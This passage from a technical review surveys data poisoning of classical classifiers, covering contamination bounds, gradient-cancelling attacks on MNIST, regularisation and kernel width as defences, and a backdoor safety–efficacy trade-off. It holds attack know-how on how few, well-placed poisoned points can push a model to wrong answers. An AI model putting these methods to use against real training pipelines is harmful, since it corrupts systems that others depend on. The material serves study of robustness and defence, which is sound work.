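An attacker who can choose which clean examples to corrupt is stronger. Theorists call this nasty noise, and the bound for it is $2b$, which is 10% at a rate of 5% and 40% at a rate of 20%. The same construction explains the factor of two. If $u$ makes up 40% of the data and the attacker flips half of those labels, the attacker has changed only 20% of the examples, but the labels of $u$ are evenly split and the learner can be wrong on all 40%.

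For learners that must finish in a reasonable time, the comparison depends on which data distributions they must handle. Blanc and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm tolerates malicious noise on every possible distribution, another efficient algorithm tolerates nasty noise at the same rate, with a somewhat larger error. If the algorithm only has to work on one known distribution, the gap between the two tolerable rates can be arbitrarily large, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

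None of these bounds predicts the damage on a particular dataset. The construction needs an input, or region of inputs, that holds $b/(1-b)$ of the clean data and whose label the learner can't infer from the rest. Most handwritten 1s and 7s resemble many correctly labelled examples, so a good learner may do better than the bound. A practical learner can also do much worse, because it minimises a loss rather than the number of examples it contradicts. When Suya and colleagues attacked logistic regression on Dogfish, for example, its error rose to more than twice the bound.

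### Linear classifiers and limited computing time

Finding the linear classifier that misclassifies the fewest examples is computationally hard, and in the worst case so is finding even a rough approximation, according to results collected in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020). Practical learners instead minimise a convex loss such as the hinge loss, which allows one extreme example to outweigh many ordinary ones.

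The smaller the margin, the more this substitution can increase the error. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and the clean points lie at least $\gamma$ from the correct boundary. In 2011 Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that, without further assumptions, a method that minimises a convex loss can guarantee an error of $q$ only if the contamination rate is at most of the order of $q\gamma$. At a contamination rate of $b$, the worst-case error is therefore of the order of $b/\gamma$ instead of $b$. With a margin of 0.1, this is about ten times the contamination rate, ignoring constants.

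Assumptions about the clean data allow better guarantees. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) compares the known polynomial-time algorithms. Kearns and Li's algorithm needs no assumptions but tolerates very little poisoning when there are many features. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) improved on it for data spread evenly over a sphere. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) covered log-concave distributions (those with a single peak and thin tails, such as the Gaussian) with equal spread in every direction.

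| Assumption about the clean data | Tolerated contamination rate | Source | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $q/d$ | Kearns and Li | 0.013% |
| Even spread over a sphere | $q^2/\log(d/q)$ | Klivans and colleagues | 0.11% |
| Margin $\gamma$ | $q\gamma\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$ | Long and Servedio | 1.5% |
| Log-concave | $q$ | Awasthi and colleagues | 10% |
| Margin and log-concave mixture | $\gamma$ | Talwar | 10% |
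| Margin and log-concave mixture | a constant | Shen | $2^{-32}$ |

In this table $d$ is the number of features. The illustrations use 784 features, a target error of 10% and a margin of 0.1, with every unknown constant set to 1, so they show only how the formulas compare. The true constants can be far smaller. Shen gives one as $2^{-32}$, or about one poisoned example in 4.3 billion. Shen made little effort to optimise it but expects only slight improvements from this approach. The guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice, but it interests theorists because the tolerated rate no longer shrinks as the target error or the margin gets smaller. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) seeks the same kind of guarantee for sparse linear classifiers, which use only a few of the features.

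Shen's algorithm first weights each example so that the weighted data do not spread too far in any direction, and then minimises the weighted hinge loss. Talwar's result covers the ordinary hinge loss, with no weighting of examples and a cap on the size of the model's weights. It therefore comes closest to the SVMs used in poisoning experiments.

Talwar's proof compares the pushes that individual examples exert on the trained model, which cancel at the end of training. Suppose the model misclassifies a typical clean point. Log-concave data have few isolated points, so a sizeable share $\rho$ of the clean examples has nearly the same score as the misclassified one. Each of these pushes the model towards the correct boundary with a force of at least $\gamma$, so with $n$ clean examples their combined force is at least $\rho\gamma n$. A poisoned example of length at most 1 can push back with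 a force of at most 1, so $m$ of them exert a combined force of at most $m$. If $\rho\gamma n > 2m$, the pushes can't cancel and the mistake can't occur. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$, this holds for fewer than 2.5 poisoned points per 100 clean ones.

Label flips are much less dangerous under the same analysis. Poisoned examples exert their full force only if they all push in the same direction. An attacker who can only change labels has to use real inputs, which point in many different directions, so most of their pushes cancel out. Talwar shows that their combined force is only about $m/\sqrt{d}$, which is a 28th of the maximum with 784 features. If the margin is at least some constant divided by $\sqrt{d}$, flipping a constant share of the labels has almost no effect on the classifier.

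The proof does not cover the usual kernel SVM. It requires a training set whose size is proportional to the number of features, and the kernel's feature space can have far more features than there are training examples. Talwar leaves this case open.

### Which models an attacker can force

Lu and colleagues apply the same balance of gradients to the attacker's problem. They fix a target model and ask whether any set of poisoning points could make training stop there. This requires the gradients of the poisoning points to cancel the gradient of the clean data at the target. If no set of points can do this, no attack can produce that model.

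For logistic regression this yields a simple threshold. Combine each input with its label into a signed input $z=yx$, so that a positive value of $w\cdot z$ means a correct answer. The gradient of the logistic loss is then

$$\nabla_w \ell = -\frac{z}{1+\exp(w\cdot z)} .$$

Let $g$ be the average gradient over the clean data and $h$ the average over the poisoning points, both computed at the target $w$. With $\varepsilon=m/n$ poisoning points per clean point, the attacker needs

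$$g+\varepsilon h=0 .$$

Multiplying by $w$ turns this into a condition on single numbers. If a poisoning point has the score $t=w\cdot z$ under the target model, then

$$w\cdot g=\varepsilon\cdot\text{average of}\ \frac{t}{1+\exp(t)} .$$

The fraction on the right is zero at $t=0$, rises to a maximum of 0.278 at $t=1.28$ and then falls towards zero again. Points with a very high score contribute little because the target model already fits them. Each poisoning point can contribute at most 0.278, which means that the attacker needs

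$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{w\cdot g}{0.278} .$$

This threshold is a ratio of poison to clean data, not a share of the final training set. The derivation leaves out regularisation. If the attacker can place points anywhere, reaching the threshold is also sufficient, and the poison can be copies of a single point in the direction of $g$. If $w\cdot g$ is negative, any positive amount of poison is enough.

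### Few points far away, or many nearby

A case with one feature and no constant illustrates the threshold. If every clean signed input is 1, any positive weight classifies all the clean data correctly and any negative weight misclassifies all of it. The clean gradient at $w$ is $-1/(1+\exp(w))$, so for the target $w=-1$ the product $w\cdot g$ is 0.731. Dividing by 0.278 gives a threshold of 263%. Targets closer to zero require much less poison.

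| Target weight | Ratio needed | Position of the signed poisoning points | Ratio needed if they must stay between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 263% | −1.28 | 272% |
| −0.1 | 19% | −12.8 | 111% |
| −0.01 | 1.8% | −128 | 101% |

All three target models misclassify every clean example and differ only in confidence. The model with weight −1 gives the wrong class a probability of 73%, and the model with weight −0.01 gives it 50.25%. The attacker needs fewer than two poisoning points per hundred clean ones to produce the least confident model, but must place them 128 times as far from zero as the clean data. A few are enough because, at that distance, each poisoning point pulls on the weight with a force of 27.8, while each clean point pulls the other way with a force of about 0.5.

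The last column comes from the same equation, with the poisoning points held at −1, the best position still available to the attacker. The attacker then needs more poisoning points than there are clean points, however modest the target. A limit on where the poisoning points may lie can therefore matter as much as a limit on their number. Talwar's guarantee involves the same trade-off, tolerating a share of poison proportional to $\gamma$ because a poisoned point of length 1 can push up to $1/\gamma$ times as hard as a clean point that lies only $\gamma$ from the boundary.

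Lu and colleagues extend the threshold to kernel classifiers by replacing each input with its transformed version. Meeting the threshold is still necessary but may no longer be enough, because the attacker has to find a real input whose transformed version lands in the right place. With an RBF kernel, the attacker also can't make a bad point more influential by placing it farther away. The similarity of any input to itself is 1, so every transformed input has length 1.

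### Least squares and other losses

Lu and colleagues show that a single poisoned point can make least-squares regression produce any target model, however large the clean dataset, if the attacker can choose any input and any number as its label. There is therefore no threshold share of poisoned points that the attacker must exceed. In tests on two-dimensional synthetic data, they reached the target at every ratio of poisoned to clean points they tried, but at lower ratios the poisoned points had to lie further from the clean data.

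In the example with one feature, an attacker with a ratio of 1% could reach the weight −0.01 by using the ordinary input 1 with a label of about −101. A ridge classifier rules this out because its labels can only be −1 or 1. With this restriction, the squared loss also has a threshold. The same calculation gives the following values for different losses.

| Loss | Most that one poisoning point can contribute | Ratio needed for weight −0.01 | Position |
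|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.278 | 1.8% | −128 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1% | −100 |
| Squared, labels −1 or 1 | 0.25 | 4% | −50 |
| Squared, any number as label | no limit | any positive ratio | depends on the label |

Regression and classification differ less than the threshold suggests. Shrinking a harmful linear classifier towards zero leaves all its answers the same but lowers the share of poison needed to produce it, eventually to almost nothing. If an attacker can place points without limit, any positive share of poison can therefore reverse the answers of a logistic regression model too, although a share below the threshold can't make the model confident in those wrong answers.

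### Gradient cancelling on handwritten digits

To test the theory, Lu and colleagues built an attack called gradient cancelling. It takes a random sample of clean training images, keeps their labels, and changes their pixels step by step to minimize the length of $g+\varepsilon h$. They then train a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together and measure its accuracy.

The targets came from altering a trained model's weights directly, which a data poisoner cannot do. For logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, this reduced accuracy from 92.35% to 21.48%, a fall of about 71 percentage points. The threshold for that target was 115%. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, that each attack achieved through poisoned data.

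| Poisoned per clean points | Gradient cancelling | With pixels kept in range | Gradient matching | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.0 | 11.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 63.8 | 26.8 | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 67.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 9.0 |

Gradient matching is a targeted attack adapted for the comparison. The last column shows results for the method from *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. At a ratio of 3%, gradient cancelling did about eight times as much damage as that earlier method.

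Restricting pixel values to the range of real images cut the damage by at least half. A restricted attacker who supplied as many images as the clean dataset contained did only slightly more damage than an unrestricted attacker who supplied 3 for every 100 clean images. The larger figures in the first column therefore don't apply to a system that rejects impossible pixel values. The figures for the restricted attacker are still only lower bounds.

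The damage also levels off as the ratio of poison rises. In a separate test with a ratio of 0.8%, accuracy fell by 8.3 points, or about ten points for each per cent of poison. Raising the ratio from 10% to 100% lowered accuracy by only three more points.

Lu and colleagues also tested replacing clean images with poisoned ones instead of adding poisoned ones to the clean set. At a ratio of 3%, replacing randomly chosen clean images reduced accuracy by 23.1 points, compared with 23.0 for adding. Losing clean data therefore made almost no difference at this ratio, although an attacker who removed the most informative images could probably do more damage.

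Neural networks lost less accuracy than logistic regression. At the same three ratios, a network with three layers lost 6, 10 and 12 points on MNIST, and a convolutional network lost 10, 20 and 24. On CIFAR-10, the larger network ResNet-18 lost 14, 16 and 18. But the attackers had chosen milder targets for these networks, which would have lowered accuracy by only 20 to 25 points even if reached exactly. The smaller losses are therefore only weak evidence that the networks are more robust.

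Sever, which removes training points with unusual gradients, was the most effective of three defences that act on the whole training set. At a ratio of 3%, it reduced the loss for logistic regression from 23 to 13 points, but at 10% only from 64 to 60. Against images with pixels in range, it reduced the loss by less than two points at any ratio, presumably because those images stand out less. Another defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. At a ratio of 0.8%, it roughly halved the loss, from 8.3 points to between 4 and 5.

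### Damage below the threshold

With a ratio of 10%, gradient cancelling did nine tenths of the damage of a target whose threshold is 115%. That threshold is somewhat uncertain because it comes from the formula for two classes. The limit that Lu and colleagues prove for ten classes is roughly 29%, but most of the damage still occurs far below that.

The threshold applies to one exact set of weights, so an attacker who falls short of it can still produce a different model that is almost as bad, or worse. When Lu and colleagues aimed at the same target with all its weights halved, the threshold fell from 115% to 54%, although the two targets make identical predictions. The loss at a ratio of 3% rose from 23 to 44 points. At a ratio of 100% it reached 80 points, more than the target itself would have caused.

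A target can have a high threshold without being harmful. In another of their examples, with three clean training points, the attacker wants to double the weights of the correctly trained model. The doubled model gives the same answers with more confidence, yet the attacker needs a ratio of 67% to produce it.

The preprint *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) claimed that poisoning becomes effective only above the threshold. The published version, which adds "Model-Targeted" to the title, reports the same accuracy figures for MNIST but limits the claim to reaching particular target parameters. The narrower claim fits the results. On a toy problem with two features, accuracy fell from 100% to zero only once the ratio reached the threshold, but the MNIST experiments show that this is not a general rule.

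Two tests on MNIST 1s and 7s in the preprint show that the damage from a given ratio depends heavily on the target. In the first, the targets were models trained on flipped labels. Those with errors of 5%, 10% and 15% had thresholds of 7%, 17% and 31%, and the attack of Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues needed ratios of 6%, 16% and 30% to come close to these models. The threshold was a good guide to the amount of poison required, and the damage was smaller than the ratio. In the second test, the target was made by altering the weights directly and had a threshold of 99%, yet gradient cancelling reduced accuracy by 24 points with a ratio of 3% and by 66 points with 10%.

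Turning the threshold into a limit on harm requires finding the lowest threshold among all models that do a given amount of damage. Without restrictions on the poisoning points, that minimum is close to zero, because every harmful model has a version that makes the same predictions with very little confidence. With restrictions, the minimum can be substantial, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that checking a large set of harmful models may be computationally infeasible.

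## Theory: what regularisation can and cannot prevent

Poisoning works by moving a classifier's weights. Regularisation penalises large weights, which provably limits how far a given share of poison can move them. But limiting the distance alone may protect very little, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged. Lu and colleagues do not include regularisation in their thresholds.

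### A cap on each point

An SVM's weight vector is a sum of training points, each multiplied by a coefficient of magnitude at most $C$, so a single point contributes at most $C$ times its length. An image with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 28, so it contributes at most 0.28 when $C=0.01$ and 2,800 when $C=100$. Adding a point also changes the other coefficients, but if the SVM has no constant term, the total change in the weight vector still can't exceed $C$ times the new point's length.

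A similar limit holds for a whole batch of poison under any convex loss whose gradient never exceeds some length $R$. For the hinge and logistic losses without a constant term, $R$ is the length of the longest permitted input. Let $J$ be the training objective on clean data, with penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, and let $w$ be the weights that minimise it. The attacker replaces a share $e$ of the examples, and training then ends at $w'$. (The letter $b$ is the constant term again in this section.)

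At $w'$ the gradient of the poisoned objective is zero. The clean objective differs from it only in the replaced examples, and swapping one example for another changes the sum of the gradients by at most $2R$. Averaged over the training set, this gives

$$\lVert\nabla J(w')\rVert \le 2eR .$$

The penalty adds curvature $\lambda$ in every direction and a convex loss never takes curvature away, so the gradient of $J$ grows by at least $\lambda$ for each unit of distance from the minimum:

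$$\lVert\nabla J(w')\rVert \ge \lambda\lVert w'-w\rVert .$$

Together the two inequalities give

$$\lVert w'-w\rVert \le \frac{2eR}{\lambda}.$$

The same bound covers an attacker who adds points while $\lambda$ stays fixed, with $e$ as their share of the final training set.

This is a version of a result on algorithmic stability, the study of how much a learner's output changes when its training set changes slightly. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved that deleting one of $n$ examples moves a regularised model by at most $R/(\lambda n)$, in the notation used here. Replacing an example is a deletion followed by an insertion, which doubles the bound, and repeating this for $en$ examples gives $2eR/\lambda$. They wanted to show that a stable learner's training error on random samples is a good guide to its error on new data. But their bound holds for every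 training set and every deleted example, so it also covers malicious examples.

The squared loss has no fixed $R$, so one point can determine the result of unregularised least squares. Bousquet and Elisseeff still obtain a bound for the regularised version by assuming that the labels lie in a fixed range. The penalty then bounds the predictions, and therefore the errors.

The bound guarantees almost nothing for the digit experiments. With 500 images and $C=0.01$, $\lambda$ is 0.2, and an attacker who replaces 100 images could move the weights by up to 56. The score of a new image could then change by more than 1,500, whereas a score of 1 already counts as safely correct in an SVM. With $C=100$, the weights could move by up to 560,000. The ten-thousandfold difference between these bounds suggests that stronger regularisation may limit the damage, but neither bound rules out a total failure.

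### When smaller weights help

Training ends where $\lambda w$ balances the average gradient of the loss. That gradient has a length of at most $R$, so the weights can't be longer than $R/\lambda$. The attacker can move the weights by at most $2e$ times this maximum, whatever the penalty. Doubling $\lambda$ therefore halves both the distance the attacker can push the weights and the maximum length of the weights.

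With weak regularisation, however, the weights are usually far below their maximum length, because the model already fits most clean examples and these no longer push the weights to grow. Poison can then have a disproportionate effect, especially in directions that the clean training images don't cover. Suppose 500 clean signed inputs each have the value 1 along one direction and 0 along another, and the attacker adds one point with signed values of 0 along the first direction and 0.1 along the second. For an SVM without a constant term, the two weights can be calculated separately. They are $\min(500C,1)$ along the first direction and $\min(0.1C,10)$ along the second.

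| $C$ | Weight from the clean data | Weight from the poisoned point | Poisoned relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 |

A new image with the value 0.2 along the second direction, opposite in sign to the poison, gets a score of $1-2=-1$ from the first model and is misclassified. The second model gives it 0.9998. Regularisation works here because 500 examples consistently support the first direction and only one example involves the second. Under a moderate penalty, the 500 examples can still raise the weight on the first direction to 1, while the single point barely changes the weight on the second.

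Lowering $C$ below 0.002 brings no further benefit. The clean examples can no longer reach their target value, so both weights shrink and their ratio stays the same.

Granziol and Flynn (2025) met the same problem of scale in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, when they analysed ridge regression under a backdoor attack. Their inputs are random numbers unrelated to the labels. The attacker adds a fixed pattern to a share of the examples from one class and flips their labels. As the numbers of examples and features grow together, the score of a new input with the pattern approaches a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The attack succeeds when the score is positive, which has probability $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

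A stronger penalty makes the weights align less with the pattern, which lowers $\mu$, but it also lowers $\sigma$. The attacker's success depends only on their ratio, which doesn't always move in one direction as the penalty increases. Granziol and Flynn found that more regularisation tended to help the attacker when there were about as many features per example as in MNIST and roughly 1% of the data was poisoned. A smaller shift in the weights can therefore go with a more successful attack. They also found that changing the share of poison affected the alignment far more than changing the penalty. The clean data in this model contain nothing to learn, so these results can't show what happens to ordinary accuracy.

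Demontis and colleagues measure vulnerability by the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. The same caution applies to this measure, because shrinking a linear classifier's weights reduces it without changing any predictions.

### The limit of very strong regularisation

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, worked out what an SVM without a constant term becomes when the penalty is very strong. If $\lambda$ is at least $R^2$, the weights are no longer than $R/\lambda\le 1/R$, so no score can exceed 1 in size. No example is then safely outside the margin, and every one of them pulls with its full force. The solution is

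$$w=\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i ,$$

the average of the signed inputs divided by $\lambda$. From here on, increasing $\lambda$ shrinks the scores and changes no answers. van Rooyen and colleagues prove that other smooth convex losses, including the logistic loss, approach the same direction as $\lambda$ grows, because all of them look like a straight line when the scores are close to zero.

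Averaging gives every point the same coefficient, so a poisoned point can't get more than a clean one. It can't get less either, however badly it fits the rest of the data. Suppose the clean average has length $a$, and the attacker adds points of length $R$ that pull in exactly the opposite direction. When these make up a share $e$ of the training set, the average along the original direction is

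$$(1-e)a-eR ,$$

which becomes negative once $e$ exceeds $a/(a+R)$. At that point the classifier reverses all its answers.

An attacker with less poison can still tilt the boundary. The poison adds a vector of length $eR$, at an angle, to a clean vector of length $(1-e)a$, so the sine of the largest possible tilt is $eR/((1-e)a)$.

| Clean average $a$, with $R=1$ | Share needed to reverse the classifier | Poisoned points per 100 clean | Largest tilt with a 5% share |
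|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 50 | 6° |
| 0.25 | 20% | 25 | 12° |
| 0.1 | 9% | 10 | 32° |

No amount of extra regularisation changes these numbers. They depend on how consistently the clean data pull in one direction, relative to the length of the longest input the system accepts. If inputs are long but mostly differ in ways unrelated to the label, their pulls largely cancel and $a$ is small. If every clean point lies on the correct side of a boundary through the origin with a margin of at least $\gamma$, then $a$ is at least $\gamma$. The table is somewhat pessimistic for images because pixel values can't be negative, so the attacker usually can't submit the exact opposite of the average and would need more points.

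Random label flips are a much weaker attack on the averaging classifier. If each label is flipped with probability $\rho$, the expected average is multiplied by $1-2\rho$ and keeps its direction. Flipping 40% of the labels shrinks the expected average to a fifth of its original length, but with enough data the classifier's predictions stay the same.

van Rooyen and colleagues tested this on a problem that Long and Servedio had devised to defeat convex losses. It has only three distinct inputs, all belonging to the positive class. They trained on 800 examples and repeated the test 125 times. With 10% of the labels flipped, an SVM with almost no regularisation had an average error of 15%, and with 40% flipped its error was 42%. The averaging classifier made no errors in either case. Strong regularisation can thus be an excellent defence against random mistakes in the labels. That is poor evidence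 about an attacker who chooses the inputs and can make all the poison pull the same way.

### The cost in accuracy

Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that a stable learner has to allow a considerable number of errors on its training data. Some of the examples it does not fit may be poison, but others will be genuine but unusual.

Strong regularisation can cause errors even without an attacker. Suppose three quarters of the clean signed inputs are $(1, 0)$ and the rest are $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The weights $(1, 2)$ give every example a score of exactly 1, so a weakly regularised SVM classifies all of them correctly. A sufficiently strong penalty makes the weights point in the direction of the average input, $(0.6, 0.2)$. Using this average as the weights gives the smaller group a score of $-0.2$, so the strongly regularised SVM has a 25% error on clean, separable data.

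On real data, the loss of accuracy from this defence varies. Van Rooyen and colleagues report results for four standard datasets, with the decision threshold tuned on the training set. On three of them, the averaging classifier was as accurate on clean labels as one trained with the hinge loss. On the fourth, its error was 19%, compared with 5% for the hinge-loss classifier. When 20% of the labels were flipped, its error stayed at 19%, while that of the hinge-loss classifier rose to 21%. On that dataset, the averaging classifier was therefore more accurate only once about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Choosing a penalty means weighing lost accuracy on clean data against protection from an attack that may never come, usually without knowing how much of the data is poisoned.

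### The constant term

Most SVMs penalise the weights but not the constant $b$, so the bounds above do not cover them. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that their SVM has no such constant and leave open whether the analysis could include it.

Under very strong regularisation, a classifier can be extremely unstable if its constant term $b$ is not regularised. The weights are so small that the score of every input is practically $b$. With 251 positive and 250 negative examples, the hinge loss is lowest when $b$ is close to 1, and the model classifies every input as positive. Replacing one positive example with a negative one moves $b$ to about $-1$, and the model classifies every input as negative. The same would happen with a million examples if the classes were as evenly matched. The model was already useless before the change, but this case shows that no general bound on the effect of replacing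 one example can shrink as the training set grows.

Penalising the constant as well restores the guarantee, because the constant then behaves like the weight of an extra feature whose value is always 1. Van Rooyen and colleagues also mention choosing the threshold on held-out data, which helps against an attacker only if those data are clean.

### Penalties that remove features

The stability bound also depends on penalising the squares of the weights. An L1 penalty, which adds up their absolute values, lacks the steady curvature that the derivation used. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) shows that stability can fail badly for the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty.

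The proof duplicates every feature. If a feature needs a weight of 1, the L1 penalty is the same whether the model puts all the weight on the first copy, all on the second, or half on each. The proof then adds one training example in which all the first copies are zero, the second copies are not, and the correct output is zero. A model that uses only the first copies fits this example perfectly, so that solution is optimal. Once the example is removed, a model that uses only the second copies is equally good on the remaining data, and the learner may return it. Its error on the removed example can be as large as any error the Lasso makes on such data. More training data does not reduce this effect.

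An L2 penalty would have split the weight evenly, because it squares each weight, so two weights of 0.5 incur half the penalty of a single weight of 1. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (2012), a later paper by the same three authors, proves more generally that a learner can't be both stable and sparse.

The construction relies on perfectly duplicated features and on the learner breaking a tie in the worst possible way. It shows that no useful worst-case bound exists for L1, but not that poisoning does more damage to L1 models on ordinary data. van Rooyen and colleagues do cite a related result by Long and Servedio, that L1 regularisation does not protect against random label flips the way strong L2 regularisation does.

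### Kernel width

In a classifier with an RBF kernel, the kernel's width is a second control on complexity. Widening the kernel (reducing $\gamma$) gives a smoother boundary but leaves $R$ at 1. The stability bound is therefore $2e/\lambda$ at every width, even though the damage can be very different for wide and narrow kernels.

With very strong regularisation and no constant term, a kernel SVM adds up votes from the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new input. Suppose the squared distance between two images is always 80 if they belong to the same class and 110 if they don't, and the two classes are equally common. The attacker adds negative images labelled positive, at a ratio of $\varepsilon$ to the clean data. New negative images are misclassified once

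$$\varepsilon>\tfrac12\big(1-\exp(-30\gamma)\big).$$

| $\gamma$ | Kernel | Poisoned points needed per 100 clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | narrow | 48 |
| 0.01 | medium | 13 |
| 0.001 | wide | 1.5 |

The simplest of these models is by far the easiest to poison. With a wide kernel, all images look similar, so the votes of the two clean classes nearly cancel and a few extra positive votes decide the result. But new positive images still score higher than new negative ones at all three widths, as long as there are fewer poisoned points than clean ones, so a threshold set on clean data would fix the problem. Whether a wider kernel is safer therefore depends on details such as how the threshold is set, and a finding about $C$ can't be assumed to hold for $\gamma$.

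### A safety–efficacy trade-off for kernel models

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studies kernel ridge regression, a kernel model with squared loss that is also used to model very wide neural networks. The attacker places $m$ nearly identical points at a location $\zeta$, all with the same false label $y_t$. Because the theory concerns backdoors, it measures the change in the score at a chosen input $x_0$ rather than the error on ordinary data.

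In this model the coefficients of the training points solve $(K+n\lambda I)\alpha=y$, where $K$ contains the similarities between training points. All the poisoned points are in the same position and so get the same coefficient. If the influence of the clean data there is negligible, each coefficient is $y_t/(n\lambda+m\,k(\zeta,\zeta))$, and together the points change the score at $x_0$ by

$$k(x_0,\zeta)\,y_t\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+m\,k(\zeta,\zeta)} .$$

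For an RBF kernel, $k(\zeta,\zeta) = 1$, and the last fraction is the proportion of the false label that the model has learned at $\zeta$.

| Poisoned points | $n\lambda=1$ | $n\lambda=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The number of copies the attacker needs grows in proportion to the penalty strength $\lambda$, but enough copies will overcome any fixed penalty. Each additional copy has less effect than the one before. The formula leaves out the opposing effect of nearby clean examples, which is reasonable for a backdoor whose trigger makes inputs unlike anything in the clean data. It is much less reasonable for indiscriminate poisoning, where the attacker has to change predictions in regions full of clean examples.

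Granziol also shows that such poison can be hard to detect. One warning sign is a direction in which the score changes unusually fast near the trigger. In a linear model, an effective backdoor always produces this sign. With an RBF kernel of width $\ell$ (where $\gamma=1/(2\ell^2)$), the squared slope that the poison causes at a distance $r$ is $r^2/\ell^4$ times the square of the change in score. At a tenth of the kernel width, the poison has 99.5% of its full effect, but with $\ell=1$ the squared slope is only a hundredth of the squared change in score.

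The trade-off in the title concerns a different kind of regularisation, which penalises how sharply the loss changes when the input changes. Granziol proves that strengthening this penalty always reduces the model's effective degrees of freedom, a measure of its capacity to fit data, and increases its error on the training set. For a linear kernel, the penalty amounts to a larger ridge penalty. A further theorem states that training with the penalty reduces the model's sensitivity along the directions that poison exploits, at an exponential rate under certain conditions. However, the proof covers only the effect of the penalty and leaves out the effect of fitting the poisoned data at the same time.

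These results are narrower than the paper's conclusion that no defence can eliminate poisoning without giving up expressive power. They cover only one penalty, and a model that fits the training set less well does not necessarily make more errors on new data, particularly if some of the training labels are false.

The explanation for RBF kernels also has a problem. Granziol interprets the penalty as widening the kernel and concludes that poison will less often be close to the trigger relative to $\ell$. But a larger $\ell$ makes any given distance smaller relative to $\ell$, so in the formula above, widening the kernel raises $k(x_0,\zeta)$ and makes the poison more effective at $x_0$. If a wider kernel does protect the model, the protection must come from clean examples whose influence also reaches further, and the formula leaves those out.

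The paper's experiments on deep networks show a trade-off. When 2% of the training images were poisoned and images were randomly cropped and flipped during training, accuracy and attack success were as follows:

| Strength of the penalty | Accuracy, 90 passes over the data | Attack success | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
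| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After the shorter training, the strongest penalty almost eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about six percentage points compared with the weakest penalty. Longer training recovered four of those points, but the network also learned the backdoor.

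## Experiments that raise the contamination rate, and why datasets differ

An experimenter can measure the effect of contamination by fixing the learner and its settings, adding increasing numbers of poisoning points, and recording the error on clean test data each time. Results for handwritten digits look contradictory. In one experiment, a single malicious image among 100 clean ones ruined a classifier, while in another, 3 malicious images for every 100 clean ones hardly affected it.

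### One bad digit among a hundred

Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM with $C=1$ on 100 images of two digits. They used 500 other images to guide the attack and measured the damage on the MNIST test images. They tried three pairs: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. In the runs they present as examples, one optimised point, 1% of the training set, raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search starts from a real digit with a flipped label, and the error at that stage, which shows the effect of a single random label flip, was much lower.

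They also added more malicious points and averaged the results over many random draws of the training data. The average error rose steadily with the share of poison, but individual draws varied widely, a variation they attribute to the small datasets. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues report that averaged runs needed about 4–6% contamination to reach an error of 15–20%. A typical attack therefore needed four to six points to do what one point did in the examples.

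### Ten digits, and an attack on one of them

Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a logistic regression classifier trained on 1,000 images of the ten digits. Adding sixty optimised points, 5.7% of the final training set, nearly doubled its error on average over ten random splits of the data. Random label flips did much less damage. The optimised points caused errors in every class, though some digits, such as 5, were easier to poison.

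Another of their attacks tried only to make the classifier misclassify 8s as 3s. With 40 poisoned points, or 3.8% of the training set, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%. This increase looks much larger than the effect of the general attack because it is measured only on 8s. About one test image in ten is an 8, so the increase adds only about three percentage points to the overall error, which is less than the share of poison.

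The same researchers tested two security datasets with 100 training examples each. Spambase describes each email by the presence or absence of 54 words. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error of two linear classifiers, logistic regression and Adaline (which uses the squared loss), rose to as much as 30%. A small neural network with ten hidden units reached 25%. On the other dataset, which describes the behaviour of ransomware and harmless programs, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models. Points optimised against one linear classifier did almost as much damage to the other, so the attacker didn't need to know which of the two was in use.

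### Two curves with different shapes

*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) reports the error at five contamination rates on digits and spam. Both classifiers were linear and used the squared loss. The digit classifier was trained on 800 images of 1s and 7s with an L1 penalty, and the spam classifier on 200 Spambase emails with no penalty. The table gives the average test error over ten random splits, with the standard deviation in brackets.

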